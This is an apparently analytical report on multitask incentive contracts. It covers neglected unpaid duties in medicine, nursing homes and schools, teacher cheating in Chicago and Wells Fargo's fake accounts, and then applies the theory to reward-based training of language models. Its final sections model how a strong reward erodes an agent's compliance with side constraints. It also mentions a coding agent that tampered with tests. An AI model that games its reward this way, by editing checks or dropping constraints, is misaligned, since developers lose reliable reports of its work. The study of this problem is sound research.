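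Doran and colleagues conclude that the paid improvements led to small losses elsewhere, meaning slower improvement than expected. Measurement that earned no payment continued to rise between the first and third years, and by more than paid measurement did.

A review of research on the scheme gives reason for more doubt. Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, found 30 studies, of which 11 had data that they could combine. They calculated how far the median activity departed from its earlier trend, in percentage points:

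| Type of care | Activities | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment introduced | 83 (72 at three years) | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| Never paid | 19 | 0.0 | −1.9 |
| Payment withdrawn | 31 | −10.7 | −12.8 |

The review does not independently confirm the neglect, because its 19 activities that never earned a payment are the same ones Doran and colleagues studied. It does show that paid care lost most of its lead over the trend within three years. Improvement may have been slowing generally after several years of new guidelines and professional education, or some activities may have been nearing the point where almost every patient already received them. In either case, unpaid care would also have fallen below its projection even if no doctor had neglected anything. Doran and colleagues tested their method by predicting the last year before the scheme from the two years before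 that, and it did well, but the trend may not have continued for four years.

The gap between paid and unpaid care isn't enough to show that payment caused neglect, because payment would open a gap by raising paid care even if it took nothing away from unpaid care.

The large falls after payment stopped don't by themselves show that doctors neglected unpaid work to concentrate on paid work. In *Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks* (2024), Matias, Jacobs and Aragón found that recorded checks of weight, cholesterol and alcohol use among people with serious mental illness changed as soon as the scheme dropped them, and again when it restored them. Doctors evidently respond to payment for a particular activity, but a doctor may stop an unpaid check because it no longer earns anything, even if the rest of the job stays the same. Some doctors may also have kept doing the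 checks but stopped recording them.

### Published scores for nursing homes

Customers' choices can reward a business much as a bonus rewards a worker. The Nursing Home Quality Initiative in the United States requires nursing homes to report some aspects of their quality to the public but not others. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, compared scores before and after it began. Quality improved on the reported aspects and deteriorated on the others, while customers became more responsive to the published scores. Lu found no evidence that homes cut the resources they devoted to quality. The pattern fits effort substitution well, since staff with the same resources apparently did better work on the reported aspects and worse work on the rest.

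In *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, Lu reports that nonprofit nursing homes responded as strongly as for-profit ones, and that their quality also fell on the less visible aspects. Charities might be expected to resist this pressure better than businesses, but in the model, tasks compete for effort even when baseline willingness is high, because even a devoted nurse has limited hours in a shift.

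### Two experiments with teachers

Two large experiments have rewarded teachers for their pupils' test scores, and neither found that the unmeasured duty suffered.

In 1998 a Dutch charity offered prizes to the teachers of 50 primary schools in western Kenya, chosen at random from 100. The prizes were household goods and clothing worth between 21 and 43 percent of a month's salary, and over two years they went to the schools whose pupils did best, or improved most, in the district exams. To stop schools from shedding weak pupils, the charity gave anyone who missed the exam a very low mark. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), in *Teacher Incentives*, report that by the second year the prize schools were 0.22 standard deviations ahead on the formula that decided the prizes. (A rise of 0.1 standard deviations takes an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 54th.)

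About two-thirds of that gain came from getting more enrolled pupils to sit the exam, and the dropout rate did not change. The pupils who sat it scored about 0.14 standard deviations higher. In the same year the charity set its own exam, which did not count towards the prizes and had mostly questions that were not multiple choice. The prize schools did no better than the others on this exam.

The teachers added exam preparation sessions outside normal hours, but they were still absent about a fifth of the time. They set no more homework than teachers elsewhere, although three-quarters of them told interviewers that they were setting more.

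The charity thus got the exam results it paid for and little else. But the broader teaching it hoped for showed no decline, as Glewwe and colleagues say it should have if the two kinds of work were substitutes. Their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest decline. On the charity's own exam, the margin of error runs from a loss of about 0.14 standard deviations to a gain of about 0.11.

The second experiment, reported in *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011), covered 300 government primary schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. One hundred schools, chosen at random, got bonuses based on the whole school's results in maths and language, another 100 got bonuses based on each teacher's results, and the rest got none. The average bonus was about 3 percent of a year's salary. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead of those in the schools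 without bonuses by 0.27 standard deviations in maths and 0.17 in language.

The pupils were also ahead in science and social studies, though their teachers earned nothing extra for results in those subjects. Social Programs That Work, a website that reviews trials of social policies, reports these gains as 0.19 and 0.22 standard deviations. One teacher usually taught every subject to a class, so teachers could easily have taken time from science to teach maths. An earlier version of the paper by Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2009) reports that pupils improved on questions designed to test understanding as well as on mechanical ones. Teachers were absent as often as before, but when they came to school they taught more, and more effectively.

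Muralidharan and Sundararaman had reasons to expect this. An earlier survey had found that a quarter of India's primary teachers were absent on any given day and that fewer than half were doing any teaching. A teacher who is often absent or not teaching can teach more maths without teaching less science. Muralidharan and Sundararaman also suggest that teaching for exams may be much the same as teaching well in Indian schools, where exams matter so much.

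The gains in science do not prove that teachers worked harder at science. A child who reads better can follow a science textbook better, and will do better in a science test even if the science lessons are unchanged. So the subjects need not be complements in the model's sense. The maths and language lessons may have been worth more than the maths and language results showed. Either explanation justifies a stronger bonus, but pupils' scores alone reveal little about what teachers do with their unrewarded time. Glewwe and colleagues also raise the possibility that some of the gain came from general exam technique, because some of the questions in the unpaid subjects were multiple choice.

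### Why the results differ

In the model, neglect equals the extra work on the measured task multiplied by the other work that each extra unit displaces. A study can find no neglect because either number is small. Muralidharan and Sundararaman mention two American experiments in which bonuses had no effect on pupils' learning. If the teachers in those schools did not respond to the bonus at all, finding their other duties unharmed would not be evidence for or against effort substitution.

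The Indian teachers had plenty of idle time, and the subjects that earned them no bonus improved. In Fujian, the fixed-wage workers had more room to speed up than those on piece rates, yet it was their work that got worse. The tasks probably explain the difference. A teacher can spend an idle hour on maths without taking time from science. Someone packing an alarm has to be both quick and careful with the same box, so working faster tends to mean checking less, however much idle time there was before. This trade-off isn't absolute, since the encouraging letter also raised output, by 9.4 percent, without a clear increase in defects. But a worker on a bonus has a reason to go further and spend less time on care.

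The strength of the incentive also differed, though it is difficult to compare across studies. In the factories, workers earned money that day for each unit above the target. The average Indian bonus was about a third of a month's salary. A Kenyan prize was worth about as much to a winner, but only 24 of the 50 schools won one, and a teacher could improve the odds only by raising the whole school's average. Glewwe and colleagues suggest that such a limited incentive encourages ways of raising the score that take little effort, while a strong reward for each teacher might encourage lasting learning. This is the opposite of the usual warning about strong incentives, but the Indian results give it some support, because individual bonuses produced a gain of 0.28 standard deviations after two years and school-wide bonuses only 0.15. The British scheme put far more money at stake than the Indian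 or Kenyan ones, but spread it over about 150 targets, each with a ceiling above which a practice earned nothing more.

Employers can also monitor duties they don't pay for, and this may matter more than either of the other explanations. Workers who expect to keep their jobs have a reason to protect their reputation for good work, even if the bonus doesn't depend on quality. Hong and colleagues report that quality did not suffer in an earlier experiment by Hossain and List, which offered bonuses for quantity in one of the same factories, on tasks where managers could see the quality of each person's work. They also describe a study in which an economics journal paid its referees to meet a deadline. The referees became faster, and their advice to the editor, who knew their names, was as good as before, but their reports to the authors, who didn't, became slightly shorter.

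In many workplaces, an employee who neglects an unpaid duty is penalized for it in some other way. A study of windscreen fitters found that piece rates worked well, but the fitters had to replace any faulty windscreen at their own expense, so quality was part of the measured task.

*Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (2025) finds that nursing homes improved several important aspects of care for inspections, then dropped nearly all the improvements as soon as the inspections were over.

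### How often people neglect the unpaid duty

Among the five main studies, performance of the unmeasured duty fell in the factory experiment and in Lu's research. It improved less than the researchers had predicted in Doran and colleagues' study, showed no clear change in the Kenyan experiment, and improved in the Indian experiment. Hong and colleagues' survey of earlier work is also mixed. It lists five studies of existing pay schemes and records that give the theory some support, four field experiments in which rewards for quantity did no detectable harm to quality, and a few others in which quality rose. These counts don't reliably show how often unmeasured work suffers, because the surveyed studies are not a random sample of workplaces, and in several of them the employer checked quality or fined people for defects.

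Where neglect appeared, it was usually partial. The British shortfall was a few percent of the patients who should have received an activity. Almost all the factory work was still free of mistakes. No one in these studies behaved like the contractor in Holmstrom and Milgrom's Proposition 1, who abandons care completely for the smallest bonus. Most real tasks are evidently imperfect substitutes, as in their general formula.

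A small average effect on a neglected duty may still matter a great deal if the duty prevents rare disasters. Most of the unpaid prescribing activities in the British study concerned patient safety, such as not giving a drug to someone it might harm. Slightly more lapses in these activities could do more harm than many missed cholesterol tests. None of the five studies estimated the value of the neglected duty, so they don't show whether the reward was a mistake.

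Most of these studies are also short. The factory bonus lasted about a day, and the workers knew it was temporary, so they could work at a pace they might not have kept up for a year. They also had no time to learn whether careless work would eventually have consequences for them. The Kenyan and Indian results cover two years, which is long enough for teachers to learn how a scheme works but too short to show whether it changes who becomes a teacher.

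The hardest problem is that nobody measured beforehand whether the tasks were substitutes. Researchers usually call them substitutes if the unpaid duty suffers and complements if it improves, so the model can fit any result. Muralidharan and Sundararaman come closest to a real prediction, because the idle time and the importance of exams in Indian schools were documented independently of their results. But Kenyan teachers were absent almost as often as Indian teachers, and they responded to the prizes by holding more exam preparation sessions. A stricter test would measure how much care people give up when they hurry, perhaps by varying the pace of work with no money involved, before introducing the bonus.

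## When the measure can be raised without doing the work

The factory workers in Fujian took less care when a bonus rewarded speed, and some British doctors may have neglected checks that earned them no payment. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a different kind of failure in a footnote. In 1989, a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography students answers to questions on the statewide tests of basic skills, in order to improve her own performance rating.

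Holmstrom and Milgrom use the Greenville teacher to illustrate the distortions that testing can cause, alongside teachers who sacrifice creative thinking to drill basic skills. But those teachers neglect work that the school wants, whereas she committed a violation by doing something the school forbids in order to raise the measure. In Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve*, the economist Steven Levitt remarks that neither side in the debate over high-stakes testing had worried about outright cheating, although opponents had worried a good deal about neglected subjects.

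Side constraints mostly prohibit actions, so an agent can obey one such as "do not edit the tests" by doing nothing. Some instructions require work, such as "run every test before you finish", and an agent can neglect those.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula, a reward for one task causes neglect of another only if the two compete for effort. A violation can occur without that competition. The Greenville teacher could have taught as well as ever and still handed out the answers, because the rating rewarded her for both.

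### A measure that points the wrong way

George Baker modelled this problem in 1992, and Feltham and Xie published a version with several tasks in 1994. In Baker's model, the agent works hardest when effort raises the measure most, which may not be when effort is worth most to the employer. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that choosing how hard to work in each situation is mathematically the same as choosing among several tasks. Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) describes a performance measure by its risk and its distortion, which is the gap between what raises the measure and what benefits the employer.

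Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, works out how much each property costs. Let *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on be the amounts of each action the agent takes. (In the teacher's contract *a* was the pay rate, which is *p* here.) The principal's true benefit is

*f*·*a* = *f*₁·*a*₁ + *f*₂·*a*₂ + …,

where each *f* is the value to her of one unit of that action. The measure is *g*·*a*, calculated in the same way, plus luck. Each *g* is the amount that one unit of the action adds to the measure. The agent's cost is

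½·|*a*|² = ½·(*a*₁² + *a*₂² + …).

With this cost function, doing more of one action never makes another harder, so there is no effort substitution. The agent also has no baseline willingness to work, so they do nothing on a fixed salary.

One more unit of an action earns the agent *p* times its *g*, and costs him as much as the amount he is already doing. He therefore does *p*·*g*₁ of the first action, *p*·*g*₂ of the second, and so on. His choice doesn't depend on *f* at all. The total surplus is

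*p*·(*f*·*g*) − ½·*p*²·|*g*|²,

which is greatest when

*p* = *f*·*g* / |*g*|².

At that rate the surplus is ½·(*f*·*g*)²/|*g*|². If the principal could see the actions and reward each at its true value, the agent would do *f*₁ of the first, *f*₂ of the second and so on, for an ideal surplus of ½·|*f*|². The share of the ideal that the measure obtains is therefore

(*f*·*g*)² / (|*f*|²·|*g*|²) = cos²θ,

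where θ is the angle between *f* and *g*, drawn as arrows. The share is 100 percent if the arrows point the same way and zero if they are at right angles. Their lengths don't matter, because the principal can make up for a measure that uses bigger or smaller units by changing the pay rate.

Noise adds *r*·*s*² to the denominator of the formula for the best rate, where *r* is again the agent's dislike of risk and *s*² is the variance of the noise. Budde shows that the surplus is then the ideal surplus multiplied by the squared cosine and by |*g*|²/(|*g*|² + *r*·*s*²). The loss from distortion remains even when the measure has no noise and the agent doesn't mind risk.

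### From neglect to harm

Suppose a school values basic skills and thinking skills equally but tests only basic skills, so *f* = (1, 1) and *g* = (1, 0). The arrows are 45 degrees apart, and the school gets 50 percent of the ideal surplus. At the best pay rate, which is 1, the teacher puts one unit of effort into basic skills and none into thinking skills. On a flat salary she would have put no effort into either, so the bonus didn't cause her neglect of thinking skills.

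Now suppose that the teacher can also drill her pupils in guessing at multiple-choice questions, which raises the score as much as real teaching does but is worth nothing to the school. Then *f* = (1, 1, 0) and *g* = (1, 0, 1). The best rate falls to 0.5, and the share of the ideal surplus falls to 25 percent. Drilling may also be much easier than teaching. If each amount of it costs her only a quarter as much, the share falls to 10 percent:

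| Drilling | Best pay rate | Basic skills taught | Drilling done | Test score | True benefit | Share of ideal surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| As costly as teaching | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 25% |
| A quarter as costly | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 10% |

The test score is the same in every row, so the school can't tell from it which row it is in. If drilling is as costly as teaching and the school keeps the rate at 1, the teacher does one unit of each. The score doubles, but the pupils learn no more than before, and the surplus is zero because the cost of her drilling cancels the surplus from her teaching.

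In another footnote, Holmstrom and Milgrom say that an agent's wasteful manipulation of the measure could replace noise in their model without changing the best contract. The same holds in the example. If drilling costs *k* times as much as teaching, the teacher wastes ½·*p*²/*k* on it, while the risk charge for a noisy test is ½·*r*·*s*²·*p*². The best rate is the same whenever 1/*k* equals *r*·*s*². But although a school can reduce noise by averaging several tests, and a teacher who doesn't mind risk needs no compensation for noise, neither of these reduces the waste from drilling.

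Their footnote covers manipulation that wastes effort, but some shortcuts also do damage. Suppose the teacher can alter her pupils' answer sheets. A unit of tampering raises the score half as much as a unit of teaching, but does three times as much harm as the teaching does good, perhaps because the school no longer notices which pupils need help. Leaving thinking skills aside, *f* = (1, −3) and *g* = (1, 0.5), so *f*·*g* = 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. At a pay rate of 1, the teacher does one unit of teaching and half a unit of tampering. The school is 0.5 worse off than if she had done nothing, and her effort cost another 0.625. A lower rate reduces the loss but never produces a gain, so no positive reward is worth paying.

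The formula gives a rate of −0.4, which would mean paying the teacher more for lower scores. But the teacher can't do less than zero tampering, so the best rate is zero. The squared cosine, 2 percent in this case, doesn't apply either, because it assumes that the amount of tampering can be negative. With these values of *g*, a reward is worth paying only if the harm from a unit of tampering is less than 2. If the harm is 1, for example, the best rate is 0.4 and the teacher still does some tampering.

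The model is an awkward way to represent a prohibition. In it, enough good teaching always makes up for a given amount of tampering, and the best contract may tolerate some tampering. Someone who says "do not alter the answer sheets" usually means that no improvement in the scores would excuse it.

The squared cosine also requires the actions to be equally hard for the agent and independent of one another. Budde's more general version compares what the agent does with what the principal would ideally have him do, rather than comparing *g* with *f*. In his example, the principal values only one of two actions, but the measure counts both equally. The original formula gives a share of 50 percent. But if the actions are complements, so that doing one makes the other easier, the principal wants some of each, and the share rises to 75 percent. If the agent is risk-averse enough, the principal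 does better with this distorted measure than with an undistorted one that has half its noise variance.

### Cheating teachers in Chicago

In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt estimated how many teachers or administrators in Chicago's public schools cheated on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice exam in reading and maths. They had every pupil's answer to every question from 1993 to 2000. Staff had plenty of opportunity to cheat, because schools generally received the exams a week or two early, and afterwards teachers or administrators "cleaned" the answer sheets by erasing stray marks and darkening faint ones.

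Jacob and Levitt looked for two kinds of evidence. One was a class whose scores jumped in one year and then grew unusually little, or fell, in the next. Pupils keep much of what a good teacher has taught them, but they learn nothing from a corrected answer sheet. If *R* is the rank of a class's average gain among all classes, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest, the indicator was

*R*(this year)² + (1 − *R*(next year))².

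The other was a suspicious pattern of answers. The researchers searched each class for the block of identical answers to consecutive questions that was least likely to have arisen by chance. They also checked whether pupils' answers resembled each other too closely overall, whether the resemblance was much stronger on some questions than on others, and whether pupils missed easy questions while getting hard ones right.

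An honest class could have odd answers or a big swing in its scores by luck. Among most classes, those with slightly odd answers were hardly more likely than others to have a big swing. Among the classes with the most suspicious answers, big swings suddenly became far more common. Jacob and Levitt estimated how many of these classes would have had big swings if the weak relationship seen in the middle of the range had continued to the top, and counted the excess as cheating. They got 3.4 to 5.6 percent of classes a year, depending on where they drew the line for suspicious answers, and in their summary put the minimum at 4 to 5 percent.

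In *Catching Cheating Teachers*, Jacob and Levitt report that their method for detecting cheating found none when they sorted pupils at random into imaginary classes. The strongest check came in spring 2002, when Chicago retested over 100 classes under conditions that prevented tampering. Scores fell sharply in the classes the method had identified as likely cheaters. Classes with large gains but no suspicious answers kept their gains, as did classes chosen at random.

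The true rate is probably higher than the estimate. When Jacob and Levitt corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class in their own data, the method caught only 4 percent of the altered classes. When they corrected six answers for half the class, it caught fewer than 60 percent. They also left out an apparently common practice, in which staff filled in blanks at the end of the test with the same letter for almost every pupil, because a teacher could claim to have taught pupils to do this.

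After new leadership made the tests matter much more in 1996, especially for low-achieving pupils, cheating by staff rose sharply in low-achieving classes but not in the others. It was less common in classes with many pupils whose scores didn't count, and in mixed-grade classes, where tampering took more effort because there were two different exams.

The cheating probably harmed pupils too. *Do the Cheated Ever Prosper?*, a conference paper, reports some evidence that pupils whose middle school scores had been falsified were more likely to drop out of high school than similar pupils.

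Cheating rose with the reward, as the distortion model predicts. But the model also implies that every teacher would cheat at least a little, because it assumes that the first bit of any action is no burden. Jacob and Levitt found serious cheating in about one class in twenty. Even allowing for cheating they missed, many teachers presumably didn't cheat, because they had scruples or feared getting caught.

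A more realistic model would add a fixed disutility to each unit of the shortcut, so that the agent takes it only when the reward per unit exceeds that amount. Suppose the shortcut takes as much effort as teaching, as in the second row of the table, but guilt adds a disutility of 0.6 per unit. The teacher then avoids the shortcut at any pay rate up to 0.6. The best rate is exactly 0.6, and the school gets 42 percent of the ideal surplus instead of 25. Her conscience therefore benefits the school considerably, but only while the pay rate doesn't exceed that threshold. Because teachers differ in their thresholds, raising the stakes a little will lead some to take the shortcut while most still won't, much as in Chicago.

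### Sales quotas at Wells Fargo

The American bank Wells Fargo told investors that it sold customers only the products they needed. It cited its "cross-sell metric", the number of accounts and products per household, as evidence of its success. Branch employees had sales goals, and many believed they would be poorly reviewed, disciplined or fired for missing them. Wells Fargo admitted the statement of facts in its 2020 *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with the U.S. Department of Justice when it agreed to pay $3 billion.

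Thousands of employees took shortcuts, which people in the bank called "gaming". Some persuaded customers to open duplicate accounts they didn't need and would never use. Much like the useless drilling in the example, this raised the measure but did the bank little good. Others committed crimes by forging signatures and opening accounts that customers had never asked for. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's announcement of the settlement, the conduct lasted 15 years.

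In the simple model, the agent does real work and shortcuts in the same proportions at every pay rate. At Wells Fargo, the share of shortcuts evidently grew as the pressure rose. By about 2010, people in various parts of the retail bank thought the goals were far too high to meet by selling products customers wanted, but the bank raised its sales plans nearly every year until 2013. Customers want only so many bank accounts, so each genuine sale is harder than the last, while the work of opening a fake account stays about the same.

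The goals also had a cut-off, so an employee who was one sale short had a lot to gain from a single fake account. Jacob and Levitt likewise warn that incentive schemes with "bright line rules" encourage cheating.

The bank's case is more complicated than the model, in which the principal sets the pay rate and the agent alone chooses the shortcut. Some managers explicitly told their subordinates to break the rules. The head of the retail bank, whose own pay depended partly on cross-sell growth, regularly heard complaints about the goals from regional executives but was unwilling to fundamentally change the sales model. The losses fell on shareholders and customers, and she was herself the shareholders' agent, working to the same distorted measure. The statement of facts has no comparison group, so it can't show how much fraud the bank would have had with lower goals. But the bank admitted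 that the goals and the pressure led to the misconduct, which it says lasted until it abolished product sales goals in 2016.

### When a second measure helps

A principal with a bad measure can add another. In the distortion model, the principal then sets a separate pay rate for each measure, and the agent responds to the weighted total, which takes the place of *g*. The new measure raises the best possible share of the ideal surplus only if it lets the principal bring the total closer in direction to *f*.

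In the earlier example of a teacher for whom drilling takes as much effort as teaching, the school gets 25 percent of the ideal. Adding a test of thinking skills that nobody can game raises this to 75 percent. Adding a second test of basic skills instead leaves it at 25 percent if the same drilling works on both tests. If the second test is open only to a different trick, which doesn't work on the first, the share rises to 33 percent, because real teaching raises both scores while each trick raises only one. More basic-skills tests, each open to its own trick, bring the share closer to 50 percent but never above it, because none of them measures thinking skills. The share would also reach 50 percent if the school measured the drilling itself and deducted pay for it.

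Wells Fargo used several measures besides the number of accounts. For some products, employees got credit only after money had gone into the new account, so they transferred the minimum amount from the customer's other accounts or used their own money. The bank gave credit for a bill-payment service only after the customer had made a payment, so employees encouraged customers to make token payments. It also rewarded employees for opening online banking profiles, which required an active debit card, and employees made up PINs for cards that customers didn't know they had. Each condition made a false sale slightly harder, but employees could meet it without making a real sale. In about 2012, a senior staff member suggested ending incentive payments for accounts that never received any money and cards that nobody used. This would have removed the reward for the simplest fakes, but probably not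 for accounts that employees had put money into.

The bank's customer satisfaction surveys should have been a better measure, because a customer with an unauthorised account has reason to complain. But some employees changed the phone number, email or postal address on the account so that the survey never reached the customer. A measure may therefore reflect good work until someone has a reason to interfere with it. Jacob and Levitt's method for detecting cheating can also be evaded. When they simulated a more careful cheat, who scattered the corrections instead of changing one block of answers, the method caught 2 percent of the classes with light cheating and 34 percent of those with moderate cheating, though it still caught nearly all of the most extreme cases.

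## Outcome-based training written as a multitask contract

The 1991 model applies to training a language model only if something in the training procedure corresponds to the pay rate and something else corresponds to the agent's private cost, because a language model earns no wages and doesn't get tired.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares designing a reward function to writing a contract. An ideal contract would state what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee everything, careful drafting is expensive, and a court can't verify some of the things that matter. Designers of reward functions have much the same difficulties. They overlook side effects, have limited time, and don't know how to compute a reward for some of the things they want. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield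 conclude that faulty rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should look for the best incomplete reward, as economists look for the best incomplete contract.

They then apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's lesson to robots. A request for coffee gives a robot two tasks, though the person asking thinks of it as one, because the robot must also avoid hurting anyone in the break room. A designer can reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but will find it hard to reward the car for making room for other drivers. The designer may therefore have to weaken the reward for arriving quickly, and sometimes it may be best not to reward an easily measured outcome at all.

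As with the home contractor, this advice works only if the agent will do some of the work without a reward. A robot trained from scratch won't, so weakening its reward for speed won't make it considerate. A language model is closer to the contractor, because developers have usually trained it on human writing, and often on following instructions, before they start rewarding outcomes. In this respect, the comparison fits today's agents better than most agents from 2018.

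### What happens to whatever the reward leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turned the argument into a mathematical model. The model describes the world as a list of attributes, each with a lower bound, and the human wants more of every one. The robot's reward, called the proxy, counts only some of them. Because resources are limited, beyond a certain point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The robot changes the world in small steps until the proxy is as high as possible.

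The paper's first theorem is that if the world settles into a fixed state under this process, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lower bound. The proof is that if a missing attribute were still above its bound, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. This would increase the proxy, so the world could not yet have settled.

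The robot neglects unmentioned attributes as completely as the agent in the 1991 model neglects unmeasured tasks when tasks are perfect substitutes. It has no habits and finds no kind of work more burdensome than another. Only limited resources constrain it, and any resources it leaves in an unmentioned attribute do nothing to raise the proxy's value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that complete neglect isn't necessarily a bad result overall. In their example, the designer of a recommendation system cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four amounts can't total more than 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 2 each, and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total value of 16. The robot first uses up the spare resources, which raises revenue and engagement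 to about 3.7 each and the total to 19.5. It then takes resources from diversity and well-being. By the time these reach zero, the total has fallen to 14.1, below its starting value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives conditions under which the human's utility falls below any given level. The first is that moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of feasible states with at least a given utility must be compact.) The second is that at least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. They explain that a trade between two attributes may be worthwhile at first but gets worse the longer it goes on, and the robot continues anyway.

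The recommender example doesn't show such an unlimited fall. The sum of the attributes' squares is capped at 100, so their total can't drop below −20. Driving an attribute below zero would also use up resources, but under the theorem's assumptions it frees them. The NeurIPS 2020 meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* noted a concern about how well the results apply to real settings.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth makes the more precise criticism that the compactness condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because the lower bounds can keep the human from ending up worse off. In one of his examples, a world contains happiness and beauty, and the proxy counts only happiness. Maximising the proxy leads to a total value of about 4.25 wherever the world starts, which is a loss if it starts with 3 of each but a small gain if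 it starts with 2 of each. The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function that limits how bad things can get, although a proxy can plainly do harm in those cases too.

Neth proposes a simpler condition, which is that some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum today and every possible world in which it is at its minimum is worse than today's. When this holds, the first theorem guarantees that maximising the proxy eventually makes things worse. The home contractor's client is in this position if her house is already carefully kept, because no amount of speed can make up for a complete lack of care. For an AI agent, probably no improvement in results could compensate for completely ignoring a constraint such as "do not delete the customer's data", but some improvement might compensate for ignoring one about how to lay out the code.

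Neth also points out that these theorems describe only the long run. They don't show how much neglect to expect from a reward of a given strength, or from an agent that starts with good habits.

### Pay minus private cost

A standard formula in reinforcement learning includes both the strength of the incentive and the starting model's habits, because it contains a penalty for drifting too far from that model. The derivation below, which is original to this report, combines this formula with Holmstrom and Milgrom's contract.

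Let *y* be one complete attempt at a task, *r*(*y*) its reward, π₀(*y*) the probability that the starting model makes that attempt, and π(*y*) the probability that the trained model does. Training looks for the π that maximises

E[*r*(*y*)] − *b*·KL(π, π₀).

The first term is the average reward. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) over the trained model's attempts. It is zero if training hasn't changed the model and grows as the trained model moves further from the original. The penalty's weight, *b*, is unrelated to the fixed salary *b* in the teacher's contract. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the objective is the same whether the rewards come from human preferences or from automatic checks, and that practical algorithms only approximate it.

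Dividing everything by *b* doesn't change which π is best, so training also maximises

(1/*b*)·E[*r*(*y*)] − KL(π, π₀).

Apart from terms she couldn't affect, the teacher maximised *a*·*t*₁ − *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂), her pay minus her private cost. The two expressions have the same form. The pay rate *a* corresponds to 1/*b*, which Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, call the "reward strength". The teacher's cost corresponds to the divergence. Control theorists have treated divergence as a cost for years. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this "control cost" to work by Todorov in 2007.

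The starting model's behavior corresponds to the teacher's baseline willingness to work. The teacher's cost was lowest at the amount of each kind of work she would do on a flat salary. Likewise, the divergence is lowest, at zero, when the model behaves exactly as it did before training. If it followed instructions in nine attempts out of ten, that is the rate it would keep without any reward for doing so.

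Training matches the contract in how the agent responds to a reward, but not in how the principal should choose one. The school had to compensate the teacher for her effort and risk, but a developer doesn't have to compensate the model for diverging and can set *b* freely. The training objective also depends only on average reward, so the model behaves like an agent who is indifferent to risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask reasons for weak incentives may still apply, but the older reason, that a strong reward exposes the agent to too much risk, does not.

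### The odds of keeping a rule

The best π has a simple form:

π(*y*) is proportional to π₀(*y*)·exp(*r*(*y*)/*b*).

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes training as reweighting the starting model's probabilities towards higher rewards. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same formula for an agent's whole sequence of steps.

Now sort the attempts into those that keep a side constraint and those that break it. Let *q* be the share that keep it after training and *q*₀ the share at the start, and suppose that breaking the rule earns *D* more expected reward than keeping it. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows how to split the divergence between good and bad answers into a part for the balance between the two groups and a part for changes within each group. The same split works here. If training changes only the balance, the divergence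 is

*q*·log(*q*/*q*₀) + (1 − *q*)·log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*₀)).

Each small increase in *q* loses *D* times that amount of reward. It also raises the divergence at a rate of log(*q*/(1 − *q*)) − log(*q*₀/(1 − *q*₀)), which is the marginal cost of compliance. Like the teacher, the model ends up where the marginal gain equals the marginal cost. That gives

*q*/(1 − *q*) = *q*₀/(1 − *q*₀) · exp(−*D*/*b*).

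Training therefore multiplies the odds of compliance by exp(−*D*/*b*). Starting from 90 percent compliance, or odds of nine to one, the results are:

| *b* | Incentive strength, 1/*b* | *D* = 1 | *D* = 0 | *D* = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 76.8% | 90% | 96.1% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 5.7% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.04% | 90% | over 99.9% |

With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, *D* = 1 is the extreme case in which the agent always passes if it breaks the rule and always fails if it keeps it. A smaller advantage can reduce compliance as much under a stronger incentive, because only the ratio *D*/*b* matters. If breaking the rule raises the pass rate by 10 percentage points, a *b* of 0.02 brings compliance down to 5.7 percent. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about pass/fail rewards in general, that any advantage in reward outweighs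 closeness to the starting model when *b* is small enough.

*D* plays the role that *C*₁₂ played in the 1991 model. A stronger reward for results reduces compliance when *D* is positive, as with substitutes, and increases it when *D* is negative, as with complements. A rule such as "run all the tests before you finish" might well have a negative *D*, since an agent that follows it will catch more of its own mistakes. When *D* is zero, the developer can reward results as strongly as she likes without affecting compliance. *D* was zero for the coding agent that repaired the program and also tampered with tests that the developer later restored.

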